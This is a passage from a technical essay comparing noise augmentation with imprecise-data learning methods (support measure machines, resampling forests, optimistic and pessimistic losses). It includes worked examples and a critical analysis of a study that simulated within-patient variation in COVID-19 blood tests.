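| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The averaging loss differs from the precise loss only when the range extends across the bend in the hinge at a margin of 1.

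The classifier gets the first record wrong. If the measurement is doubtful, perhaps because someone mishandled the sample, it is reasonable to limit how far that record shifts the decision boundary. The optimistic loss does this by reducing the penalty for the error from 1.3 to 0.8. It therefore suits errors in the training data that won't occur when the classifier is used.

The optimistic loss can make a classifier less robust to noise in use. Hüllermeier describes imprecise features as shifting the loss curve sideways by a distance *d*, which for a linear classifier is *D*. But *D* depends on the weights, so training can increase it. If the weights and the intercept all become five times as large, the margin of the first record falls from −0.3 to −1.5 while *D* rises from 0.5 to 2.5. The optimistic loss falls to zero, although the precise loss rises from 1.3 to 2.5 and the score becomes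 five times as sensitive to measurement error. A developer who uses the optimistic loss therefore needs a separate penalty on the weights.

The pessimistic loss has the opposite effect. Wherever it is above zero, it includes the term Σδ*ⱼ*|*wⱼ*|, which penalises the size of each weight, and more strongly for features with wide ranges. If a record's pessimistic loss is below 1, the classifier is right for every point in the record's box. In the worked example the loss is exactly 1, so the worst corner of the box lies on the decision boundary. Training with this loss therefore prepares the classifier for perturbations in use, provided they stay within the ranges.

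Training against the worst case can be far too cautious for random noise when there are many features. Suppose a classifier uses 18 blood values with independent Gaussian noise, and one standard deviation of noise in any value shifts the score by 1. If the training range for each value extends two standard deviations in either direction, the worst-case shift is 2 × 18 = 36, whereas the standard deviation of the total random shift is √18, or about 4.2. The pessimistic loss guards against a shift of 8.5 standard deviations, which such noise would practically never produce. It makes more sense for systematic offsets of unknown direction, because a faulty instrument or a change in sample handling could move many values together. For random measurement noise, the averaging loss is the natural choice because it weights each perturbation by how often it occurs.

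### Support measure machines

The averaging loss is by definition the loss from augmentation with infinitely many copies, if the copies come from the same distribution. Some algorithms that train on distributions average something other than the loss.

The support measure machine (SMM), which Muandet, Dinuzzo and colleagues (2012), in *Learning from Distributions via Support Measure Machines*, introduced, extends the support vector machine to inputs that are probability distributions. An ordinary support vector machine is a kernel classifier, and a common similarity function, or kernel, is exp(−γ(*x* − *z*)²/2), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards zero with distance. The SMM replaces this with the average similarity between a random draw from one distribution and a random draw from the other. For two one-dimensional Gaussians with means *m*₁ and *m*₂ and standard deviations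 σ₁ and σ₂, the average is

exp(−(*m*₁ − *m*₂)² / (2(σ₁² + σ₂² + 1/γ))) / √(1 + γσ₁² + γσ₂²)

With γ = 1, two patients with exact white-cell counts of 10.8 and 8.8 have a similarity of 0.14. If the counts have standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.0, the similarity rises to 0.30. The similarity between the first patient and another with the same count and standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.51. Noise therefore makes a patient's similarities to others more even, and the resulting classifier smoother.

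If all the distributions have the same Gaussian spread, this kernel is the same as an ordinary one with a larger bandwidth, up to a constant factor. Tuning the bandwidth of a standard support vector machine can then produce the same classifier without the imprecise data. The SMM is more useful when the noise differs between examples. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) explains that it then acts like a support vector machine with several kernel widths, which are larger for noisier examples.

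Muandet and colleagues point out that the SMM does not give the same solution as training on infinitely many points drawn from the distributions. Write *f* for the classifier's score and *P* for the distribution of a record. The two methods minimise different quantities:

infinitely many copies: mean over *P* of ℓ(*f(x)*, *y*)

SMM: ℓ(mean over *P* of *f(x)*, *y*)

The SMM averages the score first and then applies the loss. This gives the same result as augmentation if the loss is a straight line over all the scores the distribution covers. In the hinge example, both methods give a loss of 0.5 at a margin of 0.5. At a margin of 1, augmentation gives a loss of 0.10, but the SMM gives zero because the average margin is still 1.

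Muandet and colleagues proved that the difference for one record is at most twice the standard deviation of the noise, multiplied by the steepest slopes of the loss and of the score. The two methods therefore converge as the noise shrinks. The regularising effect of the noise shrinks too, though, so a small difference can still matter. For squared loss, the difference is exactly the variance of the score under the noise. In a linear model this variance is the whole ridge penalty derived in the previous section, so an SMM with a linear score and squared loss gains no protection from knowing the noise. It is the same as training on the measured values. (The paper's list of formulas for the linear kernel adds the total variance to a distribution's similarity with itself, which does not follow from the definition.)

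With a curved kernel, averaging smooths the classifier. The SMM then corresponds to the first of the two effects that Dao and colleagues found in augmentation, the averaging of features over copies. It lacks the second, a penalty on differences between the copies' scores.

### Nearest neighbours on distributions

Campagner and colleagues used an SMM and a version of nearest neighbours that compares distributions to classify COVID-19 blood tests. To compare two patients, the nearest-neighbours method squares the difference in each feature, divides it by each patient's within-subject variance for that feature, averages the two results, and adds up these averages across features. It then classifies a patient by the five closest training cases.

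White-cell counts of 10.8 and 8.8 differ by 19% and, with the biological CVs given earlier, add about 3.5 to the squared distance. Sodium values of 140 and 137 differ by only 2% but add about 19, because sodium normally varies so little within a person. A small change in a stable feature can therefore outweigh a large change in an unstable one. This scaling reduces the influence of measurement noise, but a very stable feature may have nothing to do with the disease.

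Campagner and colleagues note that the method gives the same result for Gaussian probability distributions and Gaussian fuzzy sets, because it uses only the centre and scale of each distribution. It is in effect nearest neighbours with rescaled features, and it involves no optimistic or pessimistic choice.

To classify a new patient, both this method and the SMM also need a distribution for that patient's values. The distribution's width can depend on the measured values but not on whether the patient is infected, because that is what the classifier is meant to predict.

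### Resampling forests and trees on uncertain values

Campagner and colleagues also trained a resampling forest, an ensemble of decision trees in which each tree receives a different exact version of the data. For each tree, the algorithm

1. draws a random sample of patients with replacement, as ordinary forests often do;
2. draws a level α between 0 and 1 for each sampled patient;
3. replaces the patient's values with random ones from the level cut at α;
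4. trains the tree on the result.

Each fuzzy set gives a value *x* the membership exp(−(*x* − *a*)²/*b*²), where *a* is the measured value and *b* is the width. (The paper omits the minus sign.) The new value comes from the range where membership is at least α. For a white-cell count of 10.8 with *b* = 1.2, that range is 9.8 to 11.8 if α is 0.5, and 9.0 to 12.6 if α is 0.1. Once trained, the trees vote.

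Over all levels, the values drawn this way have a standard deviation of *b*/√3, or 0.69 in this example. If a developer sets *b* to the standard deviation of the within-subject variation, the forest trains with only 58% of the intended noise. Any comparison with augmentation has to account for this difference in noise, because it may matter more than the difference between the methods.

Campagner and colleagues describe the forest as an approximate way to minimise Hüllermeier's generalised loss. But the algorithm draws values at random, regardless of how well they fit the model, so it is closer to the averaging rule. In effect, it is augmentation with one noisy copy of the data per tree, and the trees' vote averages out the peculiarities of each copy.

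Campagner (2023) proved in *Learning from Fuzzy Labels* that minimising the generalised loss exactly is computationally hard in general when the labels are fuzzy. In experiments, a label resampling method reached similar accuracy in much less time.

Resampling also takes less computation than adding copies to the training table. By the formulas of Campagner and colleagues, the computation for a resampling forest with *n* trees, *d* features and *M* patients grows as *n* × *d* × *M* × log *M*. For gradient boosting with *r* copies of each patient, *rM* replaces *M*. With 948 training patients and 100 copies, gradient boosting takes about 170 times as much computation as the resampling forest, ignoring constant factors. The advantage is less clear for support vector machines, where the stated computation grows as *M*²*r*² with copies and *M*²*d*³ for the SMM. With 100 copies and 18 blood values,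 *r*² is 10,000 and *d*³ is 5,832. The SMM is much faster if the noise is independent across features, as it was in their model, because it then takes about *d* steps per pair of patients instead of *d*³.

A single decision tree can also use the distributions directly by splitting each record's weight between branches. In the earlier example, with a count of 10.8 and a threshold of 10.5, the patient adds 0.4 to the lower branch and 0.6 to the upper one. The training algorithm chooses splits using these fractional counts, which equal the average over infinitely many noisy copies. Each patient's total weight is still 1, so a minimum number of patients per leaf still means the same thing.

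Dividing new patients in the same way makes the predictions smoother. Suppose the lower leaf gives a probability of infection of 0.3 and the upper leaf 0.7. An ordinary tree's prediction drops from 0.7 to 0.3 when the count falls from 10.8 to 10.1. If the tree divides the patient between the two leaves, the prediction drops only from 0.54 to 0.45. The diagnosis still changes if the threshold is 0.5, but both probabilities now show that the patient was borderline.

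### Imprecise labels

Developers can also make the label imprecise. In Hüllermeier's framework, the observed class can have a membership of 1 and every other class a membership of 1 − *w*. For α up to 1 − *w*, the level cut contains all the classes, so the loss is zero. Above that level, it contains only the observed class. If the loss counts errors, the loss for a wrong prediction, averaged over α, is therefore *w* instead of 1, as if the record had a weight of *w*.

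With losses that depend on the margin, the method no longer simply weights records. For small *w*, the generalised loss falls as a prediction becomes more confident in either direction, so training may lead the model to assign a doubtful record confidently to the other class. Hüllermeier tested this on 200 simulated cases with two features, switching each label with a known probability. As the share of switched labels grew, logistic regression with the fuzzy loss lost much less accuracy than ordinary logistic regression. The experiment shows that optimism helps when labels are wrong, but Hüllermeier did not perturb any features.

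Lienen and Hüllermeier (2021), in *From Label Smoothing to Label Relaxation*, applied the optimistic rule to probabilistic targets. Normally, a patient labelled "infected" has a target probability of 1. Label smoothing replaces this with a lower exact value such as 0.95, so training also penalises a prediction of 0.99. Label relaxation accepts every probability at or above a limit such as 0.9, so predictions of 0.92 and 0.99 both have zero loss. It compares a prediction of 0.8 with the nearest acceptable target, 0.9, which gives a loss of 0.04, compared to 0.22 under ordinary cross-entropy.

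On image datasets, label relaxation was about as accurate as label smoothing, and its predicted probabilities were better calibrated, meaning they more closely matched how often the predictions were right. Label relaxation helps against overconfidence, but it does not directly protect against changes in the input when someone measures it again.

### Three design choices

Hanselle and colleagues describe robust training methods by three choices. The reference distribution is the starting distribution of cases, such as the measured records or a noisy version of them. The ambiguity set contains other distributions that the developer considers possible. The disambiguation rule determines whether training minimises the average loss under the best or the worst distribution in that set.

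They place vicinal training, label relaxation and several other methods in this scheme. The table extends it to the methods above:

| Method | Reference distribution | Ambiguity set | Disambiguation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Measured records | No alternatives | Not needed |
| Noisy copies, averaging loss, trees with fractional patients | Records spread out by noise | No alternatives | Not needed |
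| Resampling forest | Records spread out by noise, with one draw per tree | No alternatives | Not needed |
| Instance weighting | Reweighted records | No alternatives | Not needed |
| Optimistic loss over feature ranges | Measured records | Other values within each range | Best case |
| Pessimistic loss over feature ranges | Measured records | Other values within each range | Worst case |
| Label relaxation | Measured records | Label probabilities close to the observed label | Best case |

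The averaging loss is in the same row as augmentation because it uses one known noise distribution, so there is no ambiguity to resolve. The optimistic and pessimistic losses need only the limits of each range, without any assumption about which values are more common. The SMM fits the scheme only if each distribution counts as a single input, which makes it ordinary training on unusual inputs. Nearest neighbours does not fit because it changes a distance rather than minimising a loss.

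The scheme also makes it easier to combine methods, because a developer can choose a different rule for each source of uncertainty. In the dataset of Campagner and colleagues, the viral test gave uncertain results for 165 patients, whose diagnosis also relied on chest imaging. One could treat those labels optimistically, since they may be wrong, and the blood values pessimistically, since they will vary in use. Hanselle and colleagues built a training procedure that allows such combinations and lets developers tune the strength of each component. They tested it on image classification and on reward models, which predict what answers people prefer from a language model. Well-chosen combinations often outperformed the best single method, but the best choice depended on the task, the measure of success and the validation data used for tuning.

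Wang and Chau (2026), in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, combine pessimistic and optimistic training in a neural network classifier with two outputs. They train one output on the largest loss over a set of possible label distributions and the other on the smallest. The outputs share all earlier layers, so the second one adds little computation. The final prediction is the average of the two outputs, and the distance between them measures uncertainty.

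Suppose 80% of annotators label a scan as diseased. Wang and Chau take this to mean that the probability of disease is at least 0.8. A network flexible enough to fit this scan individually will give a pessimistic output of 0.8 and an optimistic output of 1.0. The final prediction is 0.9, with a gap of 0.2. If only 60% of annotators agree, the outputs are 0.6 and 1.0, so the prediction is 0.8 and the gap doubles to 0.4. In both cases the final prediction is higher than the share of annotators who agreed, because the method treats that share as a lower limit.

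The method compared well with alternatives at balancing accuracy, calibration and the ability to identify cases it should leave undecided, in tests with human disagreement, predictions from another model and smoothed labels. Wang and Chau also proved a bound on the error of the averaged prediction. The bound requires that the label sets contain the true label probabilities, and it gets weaker as the sets get wider. They kept the inputs exact, so the gap between the outputs reflects doubt about the label and does not measure how much the prediction would change if someone repeated the measurement.

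## When theory predicts that added noise helps or harms

Training records contain noise before a developer adds any. A white-cell count of 10.8 is one of a range of values that the patient's blood could have given, and the same will be true of a future patient's count. A model trained on such records learns how infection relates to noisy counts, which is the relation it needs for classifying future patients.

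Statisticians have worked out this argument for regression. The measured value is *w* = *x* + *u*, where *x* is the true value, such as a patient's set point, and *u* is the error. With squared loss, the best prediction from *w* is the average outcome among patients with that measured value, and ordinary regression on measured values estimates this average. Carroll, Delaigle and Hall, in *Nonparametric Prediction in Measurement Error Models*, conclude that the error rarely needs attention if future measurements have the same error distribution. Spicker, Nazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges for Predictive Modeling With Neural Network Techniques*, apply the argument to neural networks, noting that a measured value is an error-free measurement of itself.

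A model that predicts from the imprecise value *w* may need a different shape from one that predicts from the true value *x*. If a disease occurs whenever the true value exceeds 10, its probability jumps at 10 as a function of *x* but rises gradually as a function of *w*. Kukush and Senko (2020) proved in *Prediction in polynomial errors-in-variables models* that ordinary least squares still approaches the best prediction when the relationship is a polynomial and both the values and the errors are normally distributed. Their result requires the errors to have the same size and covariance in training and in use.

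Data from several laboratories can violate this condition. Carroll and colleagues' approach then requires an estimate of the error distribution when the model is used, for example from repeated measurements. Without that estimate, the data do not determine the best prediction.

### Matching the noise in use

Suppose the outcome equals the true value *x*, which has mean zero and variance 1, and the training measurements contain independent noise with a variance of 0.2. With plenty of data, least squares gives a slope of 1/1.2, or 0.833. If the developer adds noise with a variance of another 0.2, the slope falls to 1/1.4, or 0.714. For a slope *b* and noise of variance *s* in use, the mean squared error is

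(1 − *b*)² + *b*²*s*

The first part comes from understating real differences between patients and the second from passing measurement noise on to the prediction.

| Noise variance in use | Error without added noise (slope 0.833) | Error with added noise (slope 0.714) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.082 |
| 0.2 | 0.167 | 0.184 |
| 0.4 | 0.306 | 0.286 |

Adding noise to the training data hurts when the measurements the model receives in use are as noisy as the original training data, and helps when they are twice as noisy. Models trained with and without added noise perform equally well at a noise variance of 0.29. With unlimited data, the best amount of noise to add is the amount in use minus the amount already in the training data. *Student-Teacher Learning from Clean Inputs to Noisy Inputs* (2021) derives the same optimum for many uncorrelated features with variance 1, in which the true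 weights are shrunk by a factor of 1/(1 + *s*).

Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, give an example where adding noise would make sense. Research studies often average several blood pressure readings taken under standard conditions, while clinics measure less carefully. If a single reading has a noise variance of 0.3 and the training data contain averages of three readings, the noise variance in the training data is 0.1. A developer who expects the model to be used on single readings should add noise with a variance of 0.2.

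Adapting a model to cleaner measurements is harder because the developer has to remove the effect of noise instead of adding more. Carroll and colleagues show how to do this when the error distributions are known or can be estimated, but the resulting model estimates can improve much more slowly as the dataset grows.

### Calibration and the decision boundary

Lower squared error does not necessarily mean more correct classifications. If the model above predicts the positive class whenever its output exceeds zero, slopes of 0.833 and 0.714 classify each patient identically, because both outputs have the same sign as the measurement. The two slopes therefore give the same accuracy as each other at every noise level. They also give the same AUC, because they rank the patients in the same order.

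The size of the outputs does change, which changes the calibration. If the outputs were log-odds, a measurement of 2 would give a probability of 0.84 with the first slope and 0.81 with the second. Some predicted classes also change if the threshold is not zero. With a threshold of 0.5, the first model classifies measurements above 0.6 as positive, and the second only those above 0.7.

When a classifier uses several features, adding different amounts of noise to them can move the boundary even at a zero threshold. Suppose the score is *x*₁ + *x*₂, where the features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Adding noise with variance 1 to the second feature halves its weight, so the score becomes *x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂. The score of a patient with values of 1 and −1.5 then rises from −0.5 to 0.25, which changes the patient's class. Adding the same noise to both features would halve both weights and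 leave the class unchanged. If the features are correlated or have unequal variances, however, the noise penalty can rotate the boundary even when the noise is equal. In a linear classifier with a zero threshold and no intercept, any gain in accuracy must therefore come from changing the relative weights.

### Predictors measured differently in use

Luijken and colleagues studied these effects in logistic regression by modelling a measured value as ψ + θ*x* + *u*, where *x* is the true value, ψ is a constant offset, θ scales the true differences, and *u* is random error. In their simulations, they trained each model on 2,000 patients and tested it on 2,000 new ones, whose values could have different measurement properties. The random error had a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2, compared with 1 for the true values.

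They measured calibration by a slope that is 1 if the spread of the predictions is right, below 1 if the predictions are too extreme, and above 1 if they are too cautious. These are the results for one predictor when only the random error changed:

| Random error in the new data | AUC in development | AUC in the new data | Median calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
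| The same | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Smaller | 0.66 | 0.75 | 3.11 |

Noise that is the same in training and in use lowers the AUC a model can reach but does not harm its calibration. Calibration suffers when there is more noise in one than in the other. Noise augmentation could correct the calibration slope of 0.38 by making the predictions less extreme. It could not restore the lost AUC in this model, because the model has only one coefficient and shrinking it does not change how the predictions are ranked.

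The case with the best AUC in the table also has the worst calibration. A developer who tests a model on unusually precise data could see that it ranks patients better and miss that its predicted probabilities are not nearly extreme enough. Luijken and colleagues recommend developing and testing models with the measuring procedures of the clinic where they will be used, even if a research laboratory could measure more precisely.

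In one scenario, the error variance during development was 0.5 for patients with the disease and 1 for those without it. When the model was applied to new data with equal error variances in both groups, the AUC fell from 0.73 to 0.71 and the calibration slope was 0.78. A developer who simulates less noise for patients with the disease than for those without it creates the same kind of difference. The spread of the values then helps predict the class in the training data, but it does not help on real data if the noise there does not differ in the same way.

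### Small datasets

With few patients, added noise can help even when measurements are as noisy in use as in the training data, because it shrinks the weights, which also limits errors in estimating them. Suppose the outcome in the linear example has an extra variance of 1 that no measurement can predict. With 20 patients, the standard error of the slope is about 0.22, and the expected error is lowest when the added noise has a variance of about 0.08. With 1,000 patients, the best variance is about 0.002. The benefit is slight with one feature but can be larger with dozens, since each weight has its own estimation error.

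Spicker and colleagues explain why neural networks are especially vulnerable to measurement error. The error raises the lowest achievable error on new patients, but a large network can fit noisy training data about as closely as clean data, so the gap between training and test performance widens. Regularisation can narrow this gap but, unlike repeated measurements, cannot recover the information hidden by the noise. In the linear example, averaging two measurements halves the noise variance to 0.1 and lowers the best possible error from 0.167 to 0.091, if future patients are also measured twice.

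When training data are limited, the best amount of training noise can be lower than the noise in use. Ghane, Akhtiamov and Hassibi (2026), in *Precise Performance of Linear Denoisers in the Proportional Regime*, analysed linear models that learn to recover clean data from noisy copies. When the training noise matches the noise in use and there are ten examples per feature, the error is 11% above the best achievable. The optimal training noise generally differs from the noise in use. When all features are uncorrelated and equally variable, their formula gives an optimum above the noise in use only if that noise has a larger variance than the clean data. If the noise variance in use is 0.2 times that of the clean data, the best training value is 0.14 times, but using it lowers the error by only 1%.

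Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) got a different result with neural networks in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*. They added noise to a network's weights, as imprecise hardware might, and classified small photographs. At the highest test noise, 0.07, accuracy was 59.4% after training with the same noise level and 61.4% after training with noise of 0.08. At the lowest test noise, 0.02, extra training noise made practically no difference. On a second image collection, training at the test noise level generally gave the best results on the training images but not on new ones, so the benefit of extra noise came from better generalisation. Noise in weights is only an analogy for noise in measurements, but the same reasoning about small samples applies.

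### Correct labels that increase ordinary error

Synthetic examples can do harm even if all their labels are correct. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) studies linear models with more weights than training examples. It assumes that, among all the weights that fit the training data exactly, training picks those with the smallest sum of squares.

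In their three-feature example, the outcome equals the first feature, so the true weights are (1, 0, 0). The only training example is (0, 0, 1) with an outcome of 0, and training sets all the weights to zero. Adding the example (1, 1, 0), with its correct outcome of 1, changes the weights to (0.5, 0.5, 0), the smallest that fit both examples. These wrongly give the second feature as much weight as the first. If the features are uncorrelated with mean zero, and the first two have variances of 1 and 10, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75.

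The new example improved the first weight but worsened the second, and errors in the second weight matter more because the second feature varies more. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this kind of harm cannot occur if the features are uncorrelated with equal variance, or if the examples together determine all the weights.

They found a similar drop in accuracy in neural networks trained on small photographs. Ordinary training gave 95.2% accuracy on unaltered images. Adversarial training, which uses perturbations chosen to fool the current model, lowered this to 87.3% but raised accuracy on attacked images from 0.8% to 45.8%. The drop on unaltered images shrank as the number of labelled images grew. Training with random rotations and shifts did not lower accuracy on unaltered images, which went from 94.6% to 95.1%.

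Unlabelled data can reduce the conflict between accuracy on ordinary inputs and accuracy on perturbed ones. In robust self-training, an ordinary model labels extra images, and a second model trains on the original and extra images with perturbations. With 500,000 extra images, this gave 91.8% accuracy on unaltered images and 58.5% on attacked ones. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, for linear regression without outcome noise and with unlimited unlabelled data, the second model does at least as well on ordinary inputs as the first.

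The theory assumes that perturbing an input does not change the probability of each outcome. That is reasonable for a slightly rotated photograph, but not for a white-cell count. If a patient's measured count drifts from 10.8 to 10.1, the probability of infection given the count changes, even though the infection itself does not.

### A second measurement of the same patient

It may seem obvious that a classifier does worse when someone measures its patients again. For new patients, its expected accuracy stays the same. The following argument is an original deduction, not a published result:

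1. Fix a classifier *h* and pick a random patient whose data played no part in training it or choosing its threshold. The patient has a class *y* and a personal distribution of measured values.
2. Draw two measurements, *w*₁ and *w*₂, independently from that distribution while the class stays the same. Swapping them does not change their joint distribution, a property called exchangeability.
3. Averaged over all patients, the pair (*w*₁, *y*) therefore has the same distribution as (*w*₂, *y*).
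4. Whether the classifier is right depends only on the measurement and the class, so it is equally likely to be right on either draw.

The same reasoning applies to the expected loss and the AUC. Individual predictions may still change, but on average they change from right to wrong as often as from wrong to right.

The argument fails if the second measurement differs systematically from the first, for instance because treatment has begun or the instrument has changed. It also fails if doctors repeat only abnormal results, because extreme values tend to be followed by less extreme ones. It does not cover the training patients, since the classifier may have fitted the noise in their first measurements. This affects a formula by Campagner and colleagues, which adds a term to the standard decomposition of prediction error for the expected difference in loss between two draws from one patient.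 That term is zero for a fixed classifier and new patients.

Adding simulated noise to a measurement that is already noisy produces more variance than a real second measurement would have. Suppose a patient's set point is *x* and the within-subject variance is 0.2. A real second measurement is *x* plus one error, so its variance around *x* is 0.2. The first measurement plus simulated noise of the same variance is *x* plus two errors, so its variance around *x* is 0.4.

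The table shows the effect on a simple classifier. The set points are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The true class is positive if the set point is above 0, and the classifier predicts positive if the measurement is above 0.

| Test input | Accuracy | Predictions that differ from the first |
|---|---|---|
| First measurement | 86.6% | |
| Real second measurement | 86.6% | 18.6% |
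| First measurement plus simulated noise | 82.0% | 12.3% |

The simulation lowers accuracy, which a real second draw would not do. It also produces too few flips, because the simulated value includes the first measurement's error and so stays closer to that measurement than a real second draw would. On average, a real second draw would be only five sixths as far from zero as the first.

Campagner and colleagues drew their perturbed test values around measured ones in this way. If a developer also augments the training data with such noise, the linear example applies. Augmentation lowers the error from 0.306 to 0.286 on the simulated test, where the noise variance is 0.4, but raises it from 0.167 to 0.184 on a real second measurement, where the variance is 0.2. Augmentation can therefore improve results on a test with matched noise and still worsen them in use, although the benefit of regularisation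 in a small dataset may outweigh that loss.

### Labels, correlation and offsets

Even noise of the right size can produce copies with the wrong label. A noisy copy can plausibly keep its original label when that label comes from a separate viral test, but not when it depends on the measured feature itself. If a hospital defines anaemia as a measured haemoglobin below 13 grams per decilitre, a noisy copy that moves a patient from 13.2 to 12.8 should be relabelled as anaemic.

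Errors in different features may also be correlated, for example if a change in hydration dilutes several blood components together. If two features each have a noise variance of 0.2 and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, their difference has a noise variance of only 0.04, because the shared error cancels, while their sum has a variance of 0.76. Simulating the noise independently for each feature gives both a variance of 0.4. A classifier trained with that noise relies too little on the difference and too much on the sum, whose actual noise variance is about twice the simulated one.

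A systematic offset is better handled by correcting the measurements than by training with added noise. If an instrument in use reads 0.5 too high in the linear example, the squared error grows by *b*² × 0.25. With a noise variance of 0.2, the total error is 0.340 for the original model and 0.311 for the one trained with added noise, whose smaller slope helps a little. Subtracting 0.5 from every measurement would bring the original model's error back to 0.167.

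## A simulation of within-patient variation in COVID-19 blood tests

Campagner and colleagues compared the two remedies most directly in a study of COVID-19 blood tests, posted as a preprint in October 2022 and published in a journal a year later. On test data with simulated within-subject variation, standard classifiers did no better than guessing, while most of those trained with noisy copies or imprecise data kept nearly all of their accuracy. The difference is surprisingly large, and the details of the simulation give reason to doubt that repeat blood samples from real patients would produce it.

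### Patients, noise and classifiers

Campagner and colleagues used data from 1,422 patients who came to the emergency departments of two Italian hospitals between February and May 2020, 53% of whom had COVID-19. Each record had the patient's age, sex and 18 continuous blood values. The researchers left out patients missing more than a quarter of their values, but many gaps remained. For example, 56% of the patients had no result for creatine kinase, a marker of muscle damage.

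They trained seven common classifiers: logistic regression, naive Bayes, nearest neighbours, a support vector machine, a random forest, extremely randomised trees (a forest with partly random thresholds) and gradient boosting. They mostly kept the default settings of scikit-learn, a Python library. They left out neural networks, which need more tuning and did worse than other methods on tabular data in several comparisons they cite.

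In each of 100 rounds, they split the patients at random into three groups and tested on each group once, after training on the other two (948 patients). They tested each classifier on the measured values and then on perturbed ones, with one random draw per patient.

They drew the perturbed values from a Gaussian distribution centred on the measured values, with independent noise in each feature. The size of the noise depended on the analytical CV and on a biological CV that differed between infected and uninfected patients. For uninfected patients, they took the biological CVs from published studies of healthy people. For infected patients, they estimated the biological CVs from repeated tests of 1,104 people hospitalised with COVID-19 for up to 31 days.

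They then applied both methods with the same noise model. For data augmentation, they generated 100 noisy copies of each training patient's record and trained a support vector machine and gradient boosting, the two classifiers that had been most robust to the noise. For imprecise-data training, they used nearest neighbours on distributions, the support measure machine (SMM) and the resampling forest.

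### The reported results

The random forest and the extremely randomised trees did best on the measured values, with an AUC of 0.87 and an accuracy of 0.80. The support vector machine did best on the perturbed values, with an AUC of 0.69 and an accuracy of 0.50. Labelling every patient as infected would have given an accuracy of 0.53, higher than any of the seven classifiers achieved on the perturbed values.

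The AUCs of 0.87 and 0.69 come from different classifiers, so the difference between them is not any one classifier's loss. The support vector machine lost 0.12 in AUC and 0.25 in accuracy, so it started with an AUC of about 0.81 and an accuracy of about 0.75.

Gradient boosting with noisy copies and the resampling forest did best on the perturbed values, each with an AUC of 0.86 and an accuracy of 0.79. The resampling forest's AUC was only 0.003 lower than on the measured values, and its accuracy only 0.006 lower. The SMM's AUC fell by 0.08 and its accuracy by 0.09. These larger drops fit the earlier analysis, in which the SMM averages a patient's scores over the noise but does not penalise differences between them.

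The resampling forest and the extremely randomised trees both combine 100 trees of the same kind, and they performed almost identically on the measured values. On the perturbed values, however, the resampling forest had an accuracy of 0.79 and the extremely randomised trees at most 0.50. Training on noisy values probably explains this gap. The resampling forest also draws a new sample of patients for each tree, but so does the random forest, whose accuracy also fell sharply.

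The experiment does not show which remedy is better. The two best methods use different kinds of tree ensemble, and their results on perturbed data were the same to two decimals. (The paper also gives the tree depth for gradient boosting with copies as 0, which would rule out any split. This is presumably a misprint for 10, the depth without copies.)

Campagner and colleagues called a classifier robust if the 95% confidence intervals for its performance on measured and perturbed values overlapped. By this criterion, all seven standard classifiers failed and every method trained with noise except the SMM passed. They wrongly treated overlap as equivalent to finding no significant difference. If two independent estimates are 0.800 and 0.785, each with a margin of error of 0.010, the intervals overlap, but the difference of 0.015 has a margin of error of only 0.014 and is significant. The small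 losses in performance they measured are better evidence of robustness than the overlap.

The methods differ more in the computation they require than in accuracy. With 100 copies, the training set grows from 948 records to 94,800. A support vector machine compares records in pairs, and storing all the similarities at eight bytes each would take 72 gigabytes instead of 7 megabytes. Practical software avoids storing them all at once but still has to calculate many of them. The resampling forest does not need the enlarged training set. Campagner and colleagues reported only the complexity formulas discussed earlier, not running times. They point out that augmentation works with any existing classifier, whereas imprecise data require specialised algorithms.

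### The error decomposition

Campagner and colleagues explain the losses by extending a standard formula for a classifier's expected loss on new cases:

expected loss = Bayes error + bias + estimation error + variation error

The Bayes error is the lowest loss any classifier could achieve. The bias is the extra loss of the best model in the chosen family, and the estimation error is the further loss of the model that training produces. The new term, the variation error, is the expected difference in loss between two draws from the same patient's distribution.

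Suppose the lowest possible error rate is 12%, the best linear classifier errs 15% of the time, and the trained one errs 20% of the time when each patient gives one blood sample. The first three terms are then 12, 3 and 5 percentage points, which add up to 20. For new patients, the fourth term is zero by the exchangeability argument, so the decomposition cannot explain a fall in accuracy from 0.80 to 0.50. The simulation can lower accuracy because it adds noise to measurements that are already noisy.

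They also derive an upper bound on the resampling forest's error that shrinks exponentially with the number of trees, and say that it explains the forest's robustness. But the bound assumes that the trees make their errors independently, although they all learn from the same patients. It also assumes that each tree very probably gives the same class to any two values that one patient could plausibly have, which is close to assuming robustness. Finally, the trees' estimated error rates must sum to at most 1/2, which for 100 trees means an average of at most 0.5%, whereas the whole forest misclassified about 20% of patients.

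### How much noise the simulation added

The formula for the noise is ambiguous. The diagonal of a Gaussian's covariance matrix should contain variances, but Campagner and colleagues fill it with the total CV multiplied by the measured value, which is a standard deviation. They treat the entry as a standard deviation in one worked example, so the notation may just be loose. However, the usual Python function for drawing from a multivariate Gaussian takes variances, so code that followed the formula literally would have produced different noise.

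For calcium, the analytical CV is 3% and the biological CV 1.8%, which combine to 3.5%. At the mean value of 2.20, the diagonal entry is 0.077. If this is the standard deviation of the noise, it is less than half the standard deviation between patients, which is 0.17. If it is the variance, the noise has a standard deviation of √0.077, or 0.277, which is larger than that between patients.

For lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged cells release, the error would go the other way. An uninfected patient with the mean value of 332.5 has a total CV of 6.0%, so the entry is 20.0. Read as a variance, this gives a standard deviation of only 4.5. For an infected patient with the same value, the two readings give 12.8 and 3.6. The table compares the readings for uninfected patients with average values:

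| Feature | Standard deviation between patients | Noise if the entry is a standard deviation | Noise if the entry is a variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcium | 0.17 | 0.077 | 0.277 |
| Basophils (% of white cells) | 0.27 | 0.045 | 0.21 |
| White-cell count | 4.77 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Neutrophils (% of white cells) | 13.35 | 10.8 | 3.3 |
| LDH | 218 | 20.0 | 4.5 |

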